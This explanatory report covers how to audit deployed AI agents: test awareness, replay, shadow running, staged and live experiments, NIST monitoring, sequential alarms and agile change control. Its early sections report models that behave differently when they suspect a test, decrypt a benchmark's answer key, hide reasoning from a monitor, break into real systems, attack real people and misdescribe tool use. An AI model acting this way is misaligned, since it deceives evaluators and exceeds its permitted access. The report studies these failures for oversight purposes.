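Many studies have found that models behave more safely when they mention being tested, but the correlation is hard to interpret. A crude request for bomb-making instructions looks like a test, and a model would probably refuse it anyway. To find out whether awareness of being tested causes the safer behavior, researchers have to change that awareness while keeping the request the same.

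Some experiments found that models clearly behaved differently when they were aware of being tested or watched. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation made almost all the models mention testing more often and show less bias. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when awareness of testing was removed and rarer when it was added. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once told that a monitor was watching, which shows that a model can respond to observation in ways other than behaving better.

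Other studies found that a model's awareness of being tested had little or no effect on its behaviour, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted statements about testing into the reasoning of open-weight models and found that these had a limited effect on benchmark behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on FORTRESS, a set of risky requests. Abdelnabi and Salem changed awareness by altering models' internal activity, and found that the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

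A model may act differently in a test than in deployment partly because of what it thinks the test is for. In an experiment on OpenAI's safety tests, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the correct purpose of the test raised the rate substantially, while telling it a wrong purpose lowered the rate. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. An agent that believes the test is about finishing the task may ignore a warning that it would respect in ordinary work.

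*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B was more likely to comply with FORTRESS requests when its reasoning treated them as a test of its abilities than when it treated them as a test of safety. A single figure for evaluation awareness would combine these cases, even though they have opposite effects on the result.

Awareness of being tested can also raise a score directly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 on 1,266 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark that requires difficult web searches. In two cases, after ordinary searches had failed, the model inferred that it was being tested, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key. It tried this in 16 other cases without success. The two answers barely affect the average, but they reflect the model's ability to find an answer key rather than its ability to search.

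For the refund agent, the effect depends on how often the agent suspects a test and how much its error rate then changes. Suppose it suspects a test in 80% of test conversations and 5% of real ones, and that it wrongly pays 0.02% of excluded requests when it does and 0.3% when it doesn't. Its measured error rate is 80% × 0.02% + 20% × 0.3% = 0.076%, which meets the 0.1% limit. Its live error rate is 5% × 0.02% + 95% × 0.3% = 0.286%, which is above the limit.

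A shop's auditor would struggle to detect this from the test results alone, because a few thousand conversations contain too few errors to compare. Drawing test requests from real traffic makes it harder for the model to recognise them as tests, and also reduces distribution shift. But checking whether the model recognises a test without saying so requires access to its internal activity. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need such access because without it they may soon be unable to verify rigorous safety claims about loss of control. That argument is weaker for a refund agent, whose payments the shop can check afterwards, than for a model whose developer claims it would never resist human control.

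### When a model treats real life as a test

Awareness of tests can also lead a model to mistake a real situation for a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

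In a separate incident in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test at UK AISI by interfering with software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore does not reliably explain its behaviour.

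Newer models behaved better in tests based on the incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. Improvement from better training could carry over to real use, but good behaviour that depends on recognising a test might not.

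### What a laboratory test can still establish

A failure in a test is usually stronger evidence than a pass. If the refund agent pays a forbidden refund in a realistic test, the auditor knows this version can make that mistake. The agent might have behaved differently if it had not identified the situation as a possible test, but the shop would need evidence of that before dismissing the result. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to the situation as simulated.

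A test can also show that a model has an ability, since a model that finds a serious software flaw in the laboratory can find at least some flaws elsewhere. Testers have to check how it succeeded, because models sometimes cheat. UK AISI once accidentally set a cybersecurity task that was impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test infrastructure. A low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the model may have misunderstood the task or the testers may have given it poor tools.

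Test environments are particularly useful for conditions that are rare or dangerous in real use. The auditor can crash the payment check 100 times and see whether the payment stops each time, without risking customers' money. Ordinary code that blocks late refunds will behave the same in deployment if its inputs and configuration are the same, whether or not the language model detects that it is being tested. The auditor can also run two versions of the agent on identical requests and measure how their answers differ under those conditions.

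An auditor can plan tests so that a claim about the agent's error rate still holds when the mix of requests changes. If the rate is at most 0.1% for each kind of request, it is also at most 0.1% for any mix of those kinds. Showing this for eight kinds, at 95% confidence for each, would take 8 × 2,995 = 23,960 tests with no errors. The result still depends on the agent behaving the same way outside the test, and it does not cover a kind of request that nobody thought to include. If 1% of live requests are of a new kind and the agent wrongly pays all of them, the overall error rate could reach about 1.1%, even though the agent passed every test.

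## Testing and monitoring the system in live use

The shop has to test the refund agent on real customers' messages to learn how it will treat them, but the agent does not have to answer those messages at first. The methods below are ordered by how much they expose customers to the agent.

| Method | What it reveals | What it misses | Risk to users | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
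| Replaying recorded requests | How a new version answers real messages | How customers would have replied to it | Loss of privacy | Conversation records, the new version and a copy of its tools |
| Silent running | How the agent handles today's requests | How its answers change what people do | Loss of privacy, or an action nobody remembered to block | A live feed of requests and the agent's hidden decisions |
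| Supervised sandbox | How real users respond under close watch | Behaviour at full scale without the extra supervision | Low if a supervisor can stop each action | The supervisor's agreement and records |
| Staged release | Frequent failures in real service | Rare failures and slow harms | Real, but limited to a share of customers | Results from each stage and the rule for stopping |
| Randomised live experiment | The difference the agent makes compared with the existing system | Rare failures, and effects that spread between groups | Real for everyone in the test group | Group assignments and outcomes for both groups |
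| Field study | How people use the system and why it fails them | Rare failures, and habits people change when watched | Depends on whether the study changes the service | Permission to watch and interview users |
| Continuous monitoring | Changes over time and new kinds of request | Failures that nobody recognises or records | Real for all users | Lasting access to logs, decisions and complaints |

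### Replaying recorded requests

In a replay, testers cut off a recorded conversation after one of the customer's messages and have the new version of the system answer it. OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used the share of bad answers in a replay to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They then compared the forecasts with the rates in real use.

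In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. It fixed the forecasts before looking at the results, although it had updated its software after the model's release. Across several models, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, equivalent to forecasting 15 cases per 100,000 when the true figure was 10.

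It takes much less work to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Replay was more accurate than this assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half, but no more accurate on average over all 20 kinds. It is therefore most useful for warning of large changes. Replay's worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, so an auditor with a limit of 10 would have passed the model, but the actual rate was 35.2.

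To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The rates still differed from those in real use, and this difference accounted for most of the largest errors. The replay software evidently did not match the live service closely enough, and this mattered more than changes in what users asked.

Replay also reduces evaluation awareness. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of conventional tests.

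The refund agent needs a simulated payment service for replays, because the real one would pay customers a second time. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools in coding sessions recorded from OpenAI's staff, and another model tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator could consult the original session, the code files and past tool results. For the refund agent, the equivalent information would be a copy of the shop's order database as it stood when each request arrived.

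If the agent makes no errors in a replay of all 5,000 excluded requests from last year, the rule of three supports an upper limit of 0.06% on its error rate, which is better than the pass rule requires. But that limit applies only to the agent's next answer to last year's messages. If the old program refused a customer, who then gave up, and the agent instead asks whether the kettle was faulty, the records cannot establish whether that customer would have lied.

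Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Misbehaviour rates forecast from about 100,000 of these conversations were usually within a factor of about three of the real rates. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work than for the rest. An auditor of the refund agent therefore needs the shop's own records.

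### Running silently beside the existing system

In silent running, or shadow mode, the agent receives each request at the same time as the employee who answers it. The shop records the agent's decision and blocks its payments. This test uses current requests and current database contents.

Hospitals have used silent trials to test diagnostic software. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an evaluation in Britain's National Health Service in which a system read X-rays but radiologists could not see its results. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. These evaluations varied widely in terminology, description and rationale, and no formal guidelines exist. If a shop reports a successful "silent trial", the auditor should therefore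 ask which requests the trial included, how long it ran and who judged the decisions. The leader of a project to write guidelines wants silent trials to become mandatory for medical AI, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

The auditor can compare the agent's decisions with those of employees. Reviewers can concentrate on the requests where the two disagree, but they should also sample the others, because a false story may lead an employee and the agent to the same wrong decision. The comparison works best for the first decision in a conversation. After that, the customer is replying to the employee, and the agent might have said something different.

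Silent running also cannot show what people do with a system's output. *TRIAGE*, a review of diagnostic AI, recommends silent running for detecting shifts in the data, but notes that measuring the system's effect on clinicians' decisions requires a study in which clinicians see its output.

### Supervised sandboxes and staged release

A supervised sandbox lets a company try a system with real users, within limits agreed with a regulator or another outside supervisor. The shop could invite 200 customers to use the agent and have an employee approve every payment. The auditor would see how customers respond to the agent's questions, and the employee could stop a wrong refund. But the auditor would be measuring the agent and the employee together, and customers who know about the trial may lie less. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation (2025) organised a related pilot because existing safety work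 tended to focus on the underlying models. The pilot tested whole applications, including a customer-service chatbot and an airport assistant.

A staged release removes the supervisor but limits the number of customers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends silent running first for high-risk uses. For features that directly influence users' actions, it recommends limited rollouts with stopping criteria set in advance. The shop might give the agent 10% of requests for a month and stop the rollout if it makes two wrong refunds or a single severe one.

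About 42 excluded requests would reach the agent in that month. If it handled all of them correctly, the shop could only claim with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate on such requests was below about 7%, which is 70 times the limit. Staging restricts the damage from a bad agent, but a shop this size learns little from the early stages about whether the agent meets the pass rule.

### Randomised live experiments

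A randomised experiment, which technology companies call an A/B test, assigns customers by chance to the existing system or the new one. This makes the groups similar, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the system.

The Brazilian bank Nubank used live experiments as the last step in choosing customer-service agents. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, first tested candidates on simulated customers, with imitation tools in place of the bank's systems. They screened 29 configurations of one agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, then put the chosen model into a live experiment. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

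The simulation's ranking of four earlier versions of another agent also closely matched the ranking from real conversations. Four versions are too few to show that it would rank the next one correctly, so the live experiment was still needed. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) likewise reports that, in live experiments with five agents, scores before release correlated strongly with business results afterwards.

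An auditor should check how such an experiment measures success, since a refund agent that paid everyone would also complete more sessions without human help. Wrong refunds are also too rare for most experiments to compare their rates reliably. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 0.1% and 0.3%, at the usual 5% significance level, the shop would need about 7,800 excluded requests in each group, which would take about three years to collect.

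### Field studies and NIST's ARIA pilot

Field studies examine how people use a system in ordinary conditions. They can explain why a failure happens when an experiment shows only how often it does. The study of eye-disease software in Thai clinics, for example, explained why photographs were rejected. An observer at the shop might notice that customers misread a polite refusal as a promise to pay later.

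NIST's ARIA programme tries to turn some of this into a repeatable test. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application had to do at least one of three tasks: discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals around a user's diet or give travel advice. The spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information that a system should withhold.

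NIST tested the applications at three levels. Model testing used three to eight fixed prompts for each task. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people pursued an ordinary goal of their own, such as planning a trip, for as long as they wanted and then filled in a questionnaire. Seven annotators assessed 508 conversations from the pilot. NIST (2025) gives example scores for three of the applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk.

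| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel advice | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Each overall score equals the worst of the three levels, so a good result at one level cannot offset a bad one at another. Results also differed between levels. Fixed prompts made application A look almost free of risk and application C look much worse than it did in field testing. One possible reason is that the eight meal-planning prompts included awkward requests, such as hamburgers "the more raw, the better", that ordinary users may rarely make.

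NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because each did a different task. Even differences within a row may be due to chance. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains that the scoring method does not yet capture uncertainty and is better suited to describing systems than to comparing them directly. The field testing was also less realistic than its name suggests. NIST's plan for the pilot refers to "pseudo-real world conditions", and nobody depended on the applications for a refund or a diagnosis.

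### What continuous monitoring covers

Once the agent serves every customer, the shop can keep measuring it. In the NIST report AI 800-4 (March 2026), Rao and colleagues describe what such monitoring involves. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 participants from federal agencies, companies, universities and civil society. They then sorted comments from the participants and excerpts from 87 papers into six categories of monitoring.

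| Category | Question | Main difficulties reported | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Detecting gradual decline, and a lack of reliable correct answers | The rate of wrong refunds |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs scattered across many machines | Failures of the payment check |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and high in quality? | Little research on how people and AI influence each other | Whether customers understand a refusal |
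| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour by a model | Messages written to manipulate the agent |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Complex and changing rules, and little tracking of breaches of terms of use | Whether refusals respect consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit, and harms spread thinly over many people | Whether shops using the same model all refuse the same people |

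Some problems affected every category. Participants wanted trusted standards for monitoring and did not know whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. Companies have little incentive to share incidents, and monitoring is expensive and needs experts who are hard to hire. These are practitioners' opinions, so they show what people find difficult but not how often monitoring fails. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, draft, August 2026) describes a method for designing assessments around an organisation's own goals.

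Participants also asked how monitoring differs from an audit. The shop's own monitoring isn't an audit because it isn't independent. But an auditor can check that the shop set its alarm rule in advance, recalculate the alarms from the records, and find out what staff did after each one.

### Auditing as risk control

Vadlamani and colleagues propose making monitoring the core of the audit and treating auditing as a statistical problem of "monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty". A constraint is a measurable limit, such as wrongly refunding at most 0.1% of excluded requests. The auditor keeps estimating the risk that the system is breaking the limit, and someone intervenes when that risk becomes too high. The findings guide the next update, and the audit succeeds if the updated system stays within the limit.

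This approach suits stochastic systems because the auditor does not fail a system over a single wrong refund, or assume that a system that passed in March would still pass in June. It also makes clear that the auditor has to decide how much evidence justifies an intervention. Vadlamani and colleagues presented the approach as a research agenda and did not test it on a deployed system. It is easier to apply to wrong refunds than to vaguer requirements such as safety, because the shop has already set a limit on wrong refunds.

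### Why weekly checks raise false alarms

The shop might calculate an ordinary one-sided 95% confidence interval every Monday, using all the results so far, and raise an alarm whenever the whole interval lies above 0.1%. If the shop looked only once, at a time chosen in advance, an agent exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm. Each further look increases that chance.

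With about 96 excluded requests a week, two wrong refunds in the first three weeks would raise the alarm, as would three in the first eight or four in the first 14. Over a year of weekly checks, an agent exactly at the limit has about a 14% chance of setting off at least one false alarm, compared with 3% if the shop checks only at the end. If the checks continue indefinitely, a false alarm is practically certain.

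Checking less often would reduce false alarms but leave a bad agent running for longer. A sequential test avoids this trade-off because its error rate accounts for checking after every request. Vadlamani and colleagues suggest such tests as a basis for continuous auditing.

### A sequential test for the refund agent

The test compares two hypotheses: that the agent wrongly pays 0.3% of excluded requests, which the shop considers clearly unacceptable, and that it pays 0.1%, the most the rule allows. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed results under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second. After *n* requests with *k* failures, it is:

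(0.003 ÷ 0.001)ᵏ × (0.997 ÷ 0.999)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 3, and each correct refusal multiplies it by about 0.998. The shop raises an alarm if the ratio reaches 20.

Five failures in 1,000 requests give a ratio of 3⁵ × 0.998⁹⁹⁵, or about 33, so the shop raises an alarm. Four failures give about 11, so the agent keeps running. The two failures in three weeks that set off the weekly check would give about 5.

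The threshold of 20 comes from a property of fair bets. If the agent's error rate is exactly 0.1%, the next request multiplies the ratio by an average of 0.001 × 3 + 0.999 × 0.998 = 1, so the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and cannot borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, because a better chance at $20 would be worth more than the $1 stake. The chance that the agent ever causes a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often the shop checks the ratio, and it is smaller still if the error rate is below 0.1%.

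This protection makes detection slow when there are few requests. An agent with an error rate of 0.3% would typically run for about half a year and make seven or eight wrong refunds before the alarm. At an error rate of 1%, the alarm would take about a month. An agent at 0.15% also breaks the rule, but the test may never detect it, because below about 0.18% the correct refusals lower the ratio faster than the failures raise it. The test raises an alarm only on strong evidence of a breach, so the absence of an alarm isn't the proof of compliance that the pass rule requires from the shop.

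A long period of good results can also delay an alarm. After 2,000 correct refusals, the ratio is about 0.018, and if the agent then deteriorates, the ratio has to rise from there before it triggers an alarm. The shop can detect later changes sooner by resetting the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. But the 5% guarantee then no longer covers the agent's whole time in use, and the shop has to accept an occasional false alarm.

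### Late and missing answers

The calculation assumes that the shop knows which refunds were wrong. The auditor knows which requests the policy excludes in a test, but in live use the wrong refunds are mixed in with roughly 95,000 valid ones a year, and a customer who got a refund by telling a false story will not report it. Rao and colleagues cite research that found correct answers are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after deployment.

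Some results arrive late. If a customer returns a kettle as faulty, the warehouse may discover three weeks after the refund that it works. By then about 290 more excluded requests will have arrived. If the shop counts each request as correct until someone proves otherwise, the ratio will be too low. The shop should add a request to the calculation only when its result is final.

Reviewers never identify some failures. If they recognise only half of the wrong refunds, an agent with a true error rate of 0.3% appears to have a rate of 0.15%, and the test may never raise an alarm. The auditor can estimate how many failures reviewers miss by having a second team examine a random sample without seeing the first team's verdicts. Even then, some cases will stay unclear. In the ARIA pilot, annotators gave 741 answers before calibration to a question about whether an application had broken its rules,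 and in 111 of those answers they could not decide.

Complaints are a poor substitute for reviews. A participant in NIST's workshops warned that automated surveys tend to get answers only from unhappy people. Complaints about the refund agent would reveal wrong refusals but almost no wrong payments.

### Privacy

Every method that uses real conversations gives more people a chance to read them. Before replaying conversations, OpenAI used software to remove identifying information and excluded conversations from people who had not allowed it to use their data to improve its models. Such exclusions protect users but change the sample. If dishonest customers are more likely to opt out, the refund agent's measured error rate will be too low.

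Removing details can also destroy evidence. If the shop deletes account numbers, the auditor cannot see that a refund went to the wrong account. The shop could instead replace each number with a code that stays the same throughout the records, so the auditor can still spot a mismatch. But codes do not make people anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help an outsider identify its user. The auditor may therefore have to read the records on the shop's computers and take away only totals.

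### Exposing people before anyone has shown compliance

A fair objection to live testing is that it makes customers bear the risk of a system that nobody has yet shown to be compliant. Alcobaça and colleagues recommend screening agents in simulation first, partly because live testing exposes customers to failures. Defenders of live testing can answer that some evidence can only be gathered in live use, and that the existing process makes mistakes too. If the shop's employees wrongly refuse 3% of valid claims, keeping them in charge also harms customers. The shop can only make this second argument if it has measured its employees' errors, which many companies may not have done.

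The shop can choose to accept the money it loses on wrong payments, but wrong refusals harm customers who made no such choice. If the agent handles 10% of requests for a month and wrongly refuses 2% of valid claims, about 16 customers will lose money they are owed. The shop can limit this harm by telling customers they are dealing with an AI system, letting anyone the agent refuses appeal to an employee, and paying any refused claims it later finds valid.

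None of these remedies works for harm that the shop cannot undo. If the agent reveals a customer's address to a violent former partner, stopping the trial the next day will not help. Before the first live conversation, the auditor should therefore verify the code that restricts the agent's access to records.

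## Auditing a system that changes every few weeks against requirements fixed in advance

Suppose the refund agent passes its tests in January and the shop then releases a new version every month. By December, the January results describe an agent that customers no longer use. The auditor could repeat the whole audit each month, but the shop's pass rule alone requires 2,995 conversations. Alternatively, the auditor and the shop could agree in advance which changes require a new audit and how the shop must test the rest.

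### Where agile work and compliance conflict

Most agile teams use a method called Scrum. They keep a list of wanted features, called the backlog, and work in "sprints" of a few weeks. The team picks items from the backlog at the start of each sprint, then demonstrates working software and revises the backlog at the end.

The Agile Manifesto (2001) ranks working software above comprehensive documentation, and responding to change above following a plan. *Scaling Agile Methods to Regulated Environments* (Fitzgerald, Stol and colleagues, 2013) notes that documents and plans are particularly important in regulated industries. *Meshing Agile and Plan-Driven Development in Safety-Critical Software* (Heeager and Nielsen, 2020) identifies four areas of conflict from a review of 51 articles.

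| Area | Agile practice | What safety-critical projects traditionally do |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Talk face to face and write little down | Produce formal documents that show the software is safe |
| Requirements | Write short, informal "user stories" and change them freely | Write formal requirements and discourage changes |
| Life cycle | Repeat a short cycle many times | Go through phases in order |
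| Testing | Run automated tests from the start | Write detailed test plans and test in the final phases |

These habits cause trouble for an auditor because a verdict connects a requirement, a version of the system and the evidence that this version meets the requirement. In an agile project, all three change, often at different times. Suppose a manager decides in April that the agent may also refund orders that arrived damaged after day 30. The developers edit the agent's instructions that afternoon, but nobody updates the written policy for three weeks. An auditor who examines one of these refunds from that period will find that it broke the written policy. Without a dated record of the decision, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent made a mistake or followed a new rule.

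### How QUMAS combined the two

QUMAS, an Irish company, sells software that drug makers and other life-science firms use to manage documents and comply with regulations. It had developed software phase by phase since 1994, but this was slow. Over about two years, it moved to an adapted form of Scrum. Fitzgerald and colleagues studied the new process in six workshops over 15 months. They interviewed staff from the chief executive to the developers and examined the company's documents and tools.

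QUMAS worked in three-week sprints. Quality staff who were independent of the developers audited each sprint within three days of its end, typically in half a day. They reported missing records and unfinished tasks, along with the causes, and the developers dealt with these in a later sprint. Under the old process, audits to approve a release typically took place no more than once a year.

The company did not release every sprint's product, although a vice president said it could "theoretically" do so. Before a release, the team ran a "hardening" sprint to close every open issue, so customers still received a finished, documented version. One employee described agile work as "a lot of small Vs", after the V-shaped process of conventional assurance. Outside auditors examined the development process about once a month, and each audit now took less than a day instead of two.

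Fitzgerald and colleagues conclude that agile methods suit regulated work if a company adapts them and has the right tools. They had close access to QUMAS, the company they studied, but two of the four researchers worked there. They did not set out to show cause and effect, and they did not compare defect counts before and after the change to agile methods. A mistake in QUMAS's software could cause a customer serious regulatory trouble, but it is less directly dangerous than a fault in a car's brakes.

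### Harder cases

SafeScrum is an agile method for developing software that must meet IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard. *Agile practices when developing safety systems* (Myklebust, Lyngby and Stålhane, 2018) evaluates 50 agile practices and describes safety adaptations for 31. For example, the team keeps safety requirements in a separate backlog or tags them. At the daily meeting, developers also say whether their finished work affects safety. If a safety requirement may have to change, the team first carries out a change impact analysis to find what else the change would affect. Teams integrate new code in steps because continuous integration leaves too little time to finish safety documents and consult an assessor.

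Myklebust and colleagues relied on reviews, discussions with experts and their own experience. The adaptations show how a team could comply with the standard, but the researchers did not measure whether these changes make software safer. SafeScrum also needed changes in practice. *Quality assurance in scrum applied to safety critical software* (2016) reports that Scrum's own quality checks were insufficient in an industrial project, so the researchers worked with the team to define extra tasks for a quality assurance role.

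Heeager and Nielsen studied a harder case at a large Danish pharmaceutical company, conducting 27 interviews over almost two years. In a project of more than 100 people to build a medical device, a software team that grew to about 30 used Scrum while the rest followed a V-model. The team managed to work in two-week cycles within the larger plan, but documentation and requirements were the hardest parts of the two methods to reconcile. Staff had approved the main documents early, and changing them required a long, strict procedure. The team wrote many documents only to show compliance, and few people read them.

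Large organisations have further problems. *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* (Steghöfer, Knauss and colleagues, 2019) reports on a focus group with two experts from carmakers and one from a medical device company. The experts struggled to decide which changes needed a formal change request. These requests are costly, but missing one could invalidate the safety argument, so companies made more than necessary. When a carmaker revises its requirements, its suppliers also have to update their own records by hand. Three experts cannot show how common these problems are, but they had all worked on safety-critical systems for years.

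Aerospace researchers are trying to automate some of this work. *CertiA360* (Ribeiro, 2025) proposes a tool that manages change requests and updates the links between requirements and code under DO-178C. Ribeiro finds that suitably adapted agile methods can coexist with certification and even make it more efficient, although the tool has not yet gone through aviation's qualification process for software tools.

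These studies suggest that teams can work in short cycles and still produce a stable, documented release. They also show how much teams had to change agile methods to do this. However, the studies are mostly about conventional software.

### What machine learning adds

An agile team building ordinary software can normally decide what a feature should do before writing it. With machine learning, people discover some requirements only by looking at data. The shop may not think to write a rule about photographs until it sees transcripts in which customers send pictures of someone else's broken kettle. Similarly, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy until after it released a GPT-4o update that produced flattering responses.

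An auditor who accepts only requirements written before development began will miss these problems. But if the shop can write requirements after seeing test results, it can choose ones its agent already meets. A reasonable compromise is to let the shop add a requirement at any time but apply it only to tests that have not started. Developers can then use the transcripts that suggested the photograph rule to improve the next version, which can be tested on new requests.

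Machine learning also makes it harder to limit the effects of a change. If engineers change the 30-day comparison in the old refund program, they can trace which other parts use it and rerun the tests for those parts. Retraining adjusts weights that affect many behaviours at once, so a new version could become better at handling photographs but worse at Spanish. Even an edit to the agent's instructions can cause similar side effects, because the model processes the instructions together with every customer's message.

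The auditor therefore cannot safely skip tests that seem unrelated to the change, and repeating every test takes a long time. At QUMAS, running more than 1,000 automated tests of small pieces of code took 40 to 60 minutes. If one of these failed, the developers could look for a fault in the new code, whereas a failure by the refund agent may be due to chance.

### What living traceability can record

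Companies often used to reconstruct the links between requirements, code and tests shortly before an audit. With living traceability, developers create and update these links as they work. At QUMAS, the software linked each piece of code to the task it carried out, and a check flagged any code without a task. Staff could look up at any time which build had fixed a given fault.

An auditor needs the same kind of record for every version of the refund agent. It should identify the returns policy in force, the agent's instructions, the model and its settings, the tools the agent can use and the code that blocks payments. It should also identify the test requests, the reviewers or model that judged the answers, and the person who approved the release. If each live conversation carries a version number, the auditor can look up which policy and instructions applied to any disputed refund.

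A baseline is a snapshot of everything relevant at one time. The experts who spoke to Steghöfer and colleagues found baselines hard to produce when teams kept their records in different systems. The shop also cannot keep a copy of its rented model, so once the provider withdraws a version, saved transcripts are the only evidence of how that version behaved.

Traceability also has limits inside the model. The record can show that the shop added a sentence about photographs on 3 May and that version 5 passed the photograph tests on 6 May, but not which weights carry out the rule. The auditor therefore cannot use it to predict which other behaviours may change in the next model.

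Above all, living traceability covers only versions that exist, as Mökander and colleagues acknowledge. A complete record of versions 1 to 5 shows that the shop has been careful, which is some reason to expect the same care with version 6. But version 6 may use a model that its provider has not finished training, and the earlier records cannot show how often version 6 will pay forbidden refunds.

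### Testing under a release deadline

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, describe auditing as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", in contrast to the usual pace of AI development. They propose that a company's own auditors work alongside developers before launch, when the auditors can still recommend abandoning a product. Outside auditors usually arrive after release and often have access only to the model's outputs.

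Time pressure can also weaken tests that a team has formally promised to run. In the Danish project, each piece of software needed a colleague's review and thorough testing before the team could call it finished. But the developers had to prioritize new features, so they often had not reviewed or tested their work by the end of a two-week cycle. They sometimes handed over software without proper tests, and other staff found the errors later, when correcting them required a formal procedure.

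The leading AI companies release a major model every few months, and each model can do far more things than a medical device. A company may test one model while training the next, so the time between releases alone does not show how long it tests. An auditor should ask when testing started and finished, and whether the developers changed the model in between.

If two reviewers each spend three minutes on every one of the refund agent's 2,995 conversations, each needs about 150 hours, or almost four working weeks. With monthly releases, they would finish reviewing one version just as the next arrived. The shop could hire more reviewers or accept a less demanding claim, but it should decide before a deadline forces it to.

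### Change control plans for medical devices

Medical regulators can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. They do this by approving a change control plan, which lists the changes the manufacturer may make without a new approval and describes how it will test each one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this a "predetermined change control plan".

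A manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Alternatively, it can submit a plan for future changes with its application for the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The agency proposed this approach for AI in 2019, and Congress gave it a specific legal basis in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance for AI devices, is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan loses the exemption from applying again.

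The plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. For software that looks for strokes in brain scans, one change might be retraining the model on images from a new type of scanner.

The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change. In the stroke example, it might specify where the new images come from, how many patients the test includes and what share of strokes the new version must detect. Because the manufacturer sets these conditions before building the new version, it cannot adjust them to suit the results.

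The last part of the plan, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks. For example, retraining on images from the new scanner might make the software worse on older scanners, so the manufacturer could commit to testing the software on both.

The FDA may also require a manufacturer to notify it if a device does not work as intended under the plan. Plans can cover both changes that people make and models that update themselves. In practice, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on governing updates to medical AI, manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation and still have to test every later change.

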